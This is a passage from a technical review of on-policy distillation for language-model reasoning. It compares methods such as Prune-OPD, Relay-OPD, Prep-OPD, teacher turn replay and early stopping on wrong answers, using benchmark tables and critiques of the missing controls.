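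They found that scoring only the last 20% of each answer worked worse than scoring the first 20% or scoring everything. Training on the opening also raised the models' overlap later in the answer. Again, they didn't compare these with scoring a random 20%. In their tests, Early Stopping Rollout, an existing method that cuts every answer at the same length, changed the three averages by only +0.4, −0.6 and +1.5 points.

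Prune-OPD uses overlap to decide how much to score. *Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes it as tracking top-k overlap along the answer and giving later scores less weight after overlap has been repeatedly low. It then adjusts the token limit for new answers based on how long overlap stayed acceptable. *Flash-OPD* (2026) lists settings in which the limit starts at 1,024 tokens and applies to the whole batch.

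*Prefix-Guided On-Policy Distillation* found that Prune-OPD sped up training by factors of 2.4 and 4.1 in two comparisons, but often lowered accuracy somewhat. The paper's own method has the student write several short openings and continue only those with high overlap. This method saved less time but kept or improved accuracy.

Overlap is a questionable measure of reliability, because the teacher and student can agree on a mistake and disagree over a valid solution. Shuffling Prune-OPD's weights and cutoffs among answers would show whether using overlap helps beyond reducing how much text is scored. The answers would be just as short on average, but their cutoffs would no longer depend on where the models disagreed.

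### Letting the teacher write part of the answer

The teacher can correct bad student text before it gets long, instead of ignoring it. In *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the student proposes tokens and the teacher replaces the ones it ranks poorly. If the student proposes "=" after "4 + 3", the teacher might replace it with a multiplication sign, and the student continues from there.

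The drawback is that the student won't have this help when it works alone. It practices continuing from the corrected text but not from "4 + 3 = 7", which it may still write later. Even if the teacher replaces only one token in 50, more than 98% of 200-token passages contain at least one replacement. In Liao and colleagues' bound, the teacher's error should fall, but the distance between the training prefixes and the student's own prefixes grows.

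Relay-OPD, described by Ma and colleagues, intervenes less often. The teacher takes over when its most likely next token is a word such as "wait" and no such word is among the student's five most likely tokens. The teacher writes that word and a limited continuation, then the student resumes writing. This gives the student an example of a whole correction, whereas standard distillation can only teach it how to begin one.

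The teacher then scores the whole mixed answer. On the parts the teacher wrote, the average score is the forward KL, which is never negative, so training there tends to resemble copying. The student also sees good tokens it would almost never write itself. Some of the benefit may therefore come from these examples, even if the teacher is no better at judging the student's text.

Ma and colleagues compared several methods on eight mathematics benchmarks. Their own method, Prep-OPD, combines these handoffs with a teacher trained on student prefixes. The other teachers in the table were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems.

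| Training | 0.6B student | 1.7B student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.28% | 22.51% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 24.39% | 30.75% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 27.41% | 39.37% |
| Only the first 4,096 tokens of each answer | 29.23% | 44.54% |
| Handoffs (Relay-OPD) | 29.64% | 45.35% |
| Handoffs and a prepared teacher (Prep-OPD) | 30.80% | 47.65% |

With the larger student, handoffs gained 6.0 points over standard distillation, but simply cutting answers at 4,096 tokens gained 5.2. The handoffs reached their result with about half the computation. Showing that the rule picks useful moments would require a control that gives the teacher the same number of turns at random points.

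*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* replaces even more of the student's text by having the teacher rewrite complete answers. It worked badly here, bringing the larger student to only 28.97%. The rewritten answers may have been too different from what the student would write itself, but the method differs from the others in more than one way.

Instead of mixing the two models' text, a developer can also improve the student first. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students that copied teacher text before on-policy distillation solved more problems, and solved them more reliably, than students that spent the same number of updates on copying alone. The on-policy stage also helped more after more copying. The student still writes all the text in that stage, so this approach doesn't create the mismatch that mixing does.

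### Replaying the teacher's earlier turns

In tasks with several turns, Liao and colleagues use text from stored runs of the teacher for everything before the turn that the student is learning. These runs can come from the teacher's own reinforcement learning, so nobody has to collect more. Training makes no tool calls, and each rollout is at least four times faster than in standard distillation.

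The method chooses early turns more often, because later ones depend on more choices that the student might not have made. The following ratio measures this mismatch at turn t:

ratio = product over all earlier turns of (student's probability of the teacher's turn / teacher's probability of that turn)

The teacher chose these turns, so most of the factors are below 1 and the ratio tends to shrink as the run gets longer. If each factor is 0.6, the ratio after five turns is 0.08. Liao and colleagues replace the noisy ratio with a simple rule that chooses turn t with a probability proportional to 0.6^t, so the sixth turn appears in training about 8% as often as the first.

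In mathematics, students with 4 billion parameters gained 1.4 to 2.7 points, but one with 8 billion gained only 0.3. A student trained on both mathematics and search averaged 55.3% in mathematics, compared with 55.4% for standard distillation. So the method's clearest advantage is that training takes fewer resources.

The method changes both which model writes the prefix of earlier turns and how often training uses early turns, so either change, or both, could explain the accuracy gains. Liao and colleagues found that favoring early turns helped when the teacher had written the prefixes, but the standard distillation they compared against weighted all turns equally. Running standard distillation with the same preference for early turns would show how much the teacher's prefixes contribute.

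### Testing an intervention by what follows it

*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the teacher's help is useful before training on it. The paper uses simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

They first examined 1,000 failed student runs. In each, they found the turn on which the teacher disagreed most with the student, replaced it with one written by the teacher, and let the student finish the run. This improved 30.9% of the runs, compared with 5.7% when the teacher replaced a random turn. In the shopping and science tasks, which have graded scores, the teacher's turn made 19.0% of the runs worse.

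A student that samples its choices would sometimes do better on a second attempt without any help. Comparing against random turns controls for part of this, but the turns with the most disagreement might come earlier and leave more of the run to change. Having the student retake the same turn itself would be a fairer baseline.

The training method adds a test to this procedure. After the teacher's turn, the student continues for a few turns, and the program calculates the share of the student's tokens that have positive scores. It does the same for the original continuation, and adds the teacher's turn to the training data only if the continuation after it has the higher share.

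With a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, average success was 16.6 points higher than with standard distillation. But the method also uses a curriculum, which alone accounts for 8.9 of those points. In the curriculum, the student first completes only the last turns of successful runs and gradually takes over earlier ones.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately with a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through reinforcement learning:

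| Training | Household tasks | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 67.4% | 64.0% |
| Curriculum only | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| With the teacher taking a random turn | 62.3% | 60.3% |
| With the teacher taking the turn of most disagreement | 71.9% | 64.3% |
| The same, with the test of what follows | 74.1% | 66.3% |

This is one of the few studies with a random control. Interventions at points of strong disagreement clearly helped, while those at random turns did harm. The evidence for the test itself is weaker, because it added about 2 points, which is less than the standard deviation over three training runs without it (5.8 points on household tasks and 3.2 on shopping).

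The test also relies on the teacher's scores. An intervention passes if the student then writes more text that the teacher scores as likely, whether or not the student completes the task. The test therefore doesn't need success labels, but it can't detect a mistake that the teacher scores as likely.

### Training the teacher on student prefixes

The methods so far leave the teacher's predictions as they are. Zhang and colleagues instead retrain the teacher to continue from student text, in a method called Student-Prefix Teacher Adaptation:

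1. The initial student writes four answers to each training problem, and the program keeps one at random.
2. The program cuts that answer at a random point between 1% and 90% of its length.
3. The teacher writes eight continuations from the cut. Each earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens in successful continuations more likely and those in failed ones less likely. The student's tokens serve only as context.
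5. The teacher's parameters are then fixed, and standard on-policy distillation starts from the initial student.

The reward doesn't require the teacher to agree with the student, and no one has to mark where the student went wrong. As a control, Zhang and colleagues gave another copy of the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on whole problems. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five sets of competition problems:

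| Teacher and student | Before distillation | Original teacher | Teacher trained on whole problems | Teacher trained on student prefixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 12.49% | 31.52% | 31.97% | 35.30% |
| DeepSeek 7B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 30.20% | 32.36% | 33.23% |
| JustRL-1.5B, DeepSeek 1.5B | 29.58% | 41.97% | | 42.79% |

The gains over standard distillation are 3.78, 3.03 and 0.82 points. Ordinary teacher training explains little of the first gain but most of the second, to which student prefixes added only 0.87 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the 0.82-point difference as an established improvement.

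The Qwen3-4B teacher lost 6.60 points on clean problems, yet its student improved more than the student of the teacher trained on whole problems. This is direct evidence that a teacher's accuracy on student prefixes matters separately from its benchmark score. The drop could still be a problem for a developer who wants to use the same teacher for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues didn't test other subjects.

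The retrained teacher may have learned to repair this student's mistakes, to continue any unfinished solution, or to start the problem again. Retraining the teacher on equally long prefixes written by itself or by an unrelated model would help distinguish these explanations.

In Prep-OPD, Ma and colleagues trained their teacher on prefixes from the 1.7-billion-parameter student, then used it to train both that student and the 0.6-billion-parameter one. Both improved, which is some evidence that the teacher doesn't learn only one student's habits.

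Most of Prep-OPD's 8.28-point gain over standard distillation comes with the handoffs, which helps explain why it is much larger than the gains reported by Zhang and colleagues. Compared with Relay-OPD, which has handoffs and a teacher trained on whole problems, Prep-OPD added 2.30 points for the larger student and 1.15 for the smaller one. The corresponding figures from Zhang and colleagues are 3.33 and 0.87. Training the teacher on student prefixes therefore seems to add roughly 1 to 3 points over ordinary teacher training. Ma and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds, and Prep-OPD scored higher each time. They also report that student prefixes were the better training material with or without handoffs.

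Retraining the teacher takes computation that is not counted in the student's training. When Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of their method, using new prefixes from the improved student, the student's average rose from 35.30% to 36.57%. But the student also trained for longer, so it might have improved even with the original teacher.

### Checking against the correct answer

When a program can check answers, it can also help decide when to use the teacher. The simplest way is to decide before the student trains on a problem. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) checks the teacher's answers to each problem. If the teacher is reliable enough on that problem, the student trains on the teacher's scores. Otherwise, it trains on an outcome reward.

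In training on a mix of mathematics, coding and instruction following, this raised the average score over seven benchmarks by 1.14 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 0.95 points for a 35-billion-parameter student. The extra work mostly uses processors that would otherwise be idle while the student writes. In one run with the larger student, each training step took 5.9% longer.

Checking whether the teacher can solve a problem from the start misses the main source of unreliability, because a teacher that passes may still fail when continuing from a student's prefix. The check may also discard useful scores, since Yang and colleagues found that students learned at least as much from problems their teachers had failed. Some of the gain could come from the outcome reward alone. Sending the same number of randomly chosen problems to reinforcement learning would test whether the teacher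 check matters.

Gan and colleagues apply the check to whole student answers. They leave out answers whose total score conflicts with the outcome, which raised average accuracy by 5.1 points over standard distillation. Nearly all totals are negative, so the filter mostly removes correct answers, and many of the remaining answers are wrong ones to which the teacher also assigns low probability.

They also removed each kind of conflict separately and measured the share of problems the student solved at least once in several attempts. The share was 60.63% without the correct answers that had negative totals, 59.75% without the wrong answers that had positive totals, and 61.56% without either. The differences are surprisingly small given that the second kind of conflict is much rarer. Those few wrong answers may be unusually harmful, perhaps because some contain the high-scoring loops that appear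 when training collapses. Removing equal numbers of random answers would show how much of the effect comes from the conflict itself.

Related methods use the outcome in other ways. *DiffGate* sends whole answers either to the teacher or to reinforcement learning, and *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* adjusts each answer's update according to whether the outcome and the teacher's total score agree. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) weights the teacher's signal for each token by its predicted effect on the reward and reverses signals predicted to be harmful.

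### Stopping early only when the answer is wrong

In their self-distillation method, Wang and colleagues decide how much of an answer to score based on whether it is correct, because their teacher's recovery accuracy fell only over the course of incorrect answers.

The method applies forward KL to every token of a correct student answer. For an incorrect answer, it applies reverse KL to the first 100 tokens and ignores the rest. Wang and colleagues chose 100 because, from about that point on, the teacher's average entropy stayed higher on incorrect answers than on correct ones. Cutoffs close to 100 worked about as well.

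The reason for switching divergence is that forward KL strongly reinforces tokens the student underuses but limits the penalty on tokens it overuses, while reverse KL does not limit that penalty. In the form used for these updates, a token's advantage is q/p − 1 under forward KL and ln(q/p) under reverse KL, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the teacher's probability is a hundredth of the student's, the advantage is −0.99 under forward KL and −4.6 under reverse KL. If it is a hundred times the student's, the advantages are 99 and 4.6.

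The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.1% | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| Standard self-distillation | 42.3% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Stopping every answer early | 38.2% | 61.4% | 63.7% |
| Stopping only wrong answers early | 44.4% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

The gains over standard self-distillation are 2.1, 2.3 and 2.7 points, while Early Stopping Rollout, which cuts every answer, did no better than the standard method. In a more direct test on the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues kept their choice of divergence but cut correct answers at 100 tokens as well as wrong ones, and accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. It also fell when they scored wrong answers in full, used only one divergence, or swapped the two divergences.

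These experiments support the idea that the right place to stop scoring depends on whether the student has gone wrong. But the cutoff also changes the strength of the updates. The method averages the loss over the scored tokens in each answer, so cutting a wrong answer from 10,000 tokens to 100 makes each of those 100 tokens count a hundred times as much. A control that tests reliability alone would leave the later tokens out of the loss without increasing the weight of the earlier ones. Cutting an equal share of answers at random would be another useful control.

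Scoring less of the wrong answers seems to reduce damage to other skills. Training on mathematics lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's coding score from 53.5% to 45.5% with standard self-distillation, but only to 52.5% with this method.

### Tasks without a checkable answer

The checks work for mathematics and for programs with tests. They help least with tasks such as judging a long argument or proposing a research plan, where no one can quickly verify the result. A developer would also find it hard to notice on these tasks that the student had learned something wrong from the teacher's scores.

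Training the teacher on student prefixes may have an advantage here, because it needs correct answers only while the teacher is learning. A teacher could learn to recover from mistakes in mathematics and then score student text in another field. But Zhang and colleagues tested only mathematics, so there is no evidence yet that the skill carries over.

A developer without correct answers can stop early, use overlap or let the teacher intervene. These methods rely on a token's position or the models' own probabilities to decide what to trust, and neither position nor probability shows whether the student's reasoning is right. Choosing a cutoff also usually requires a benchmark with known answers. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, for example, used AIME 2024 to choose which version of each student to report.
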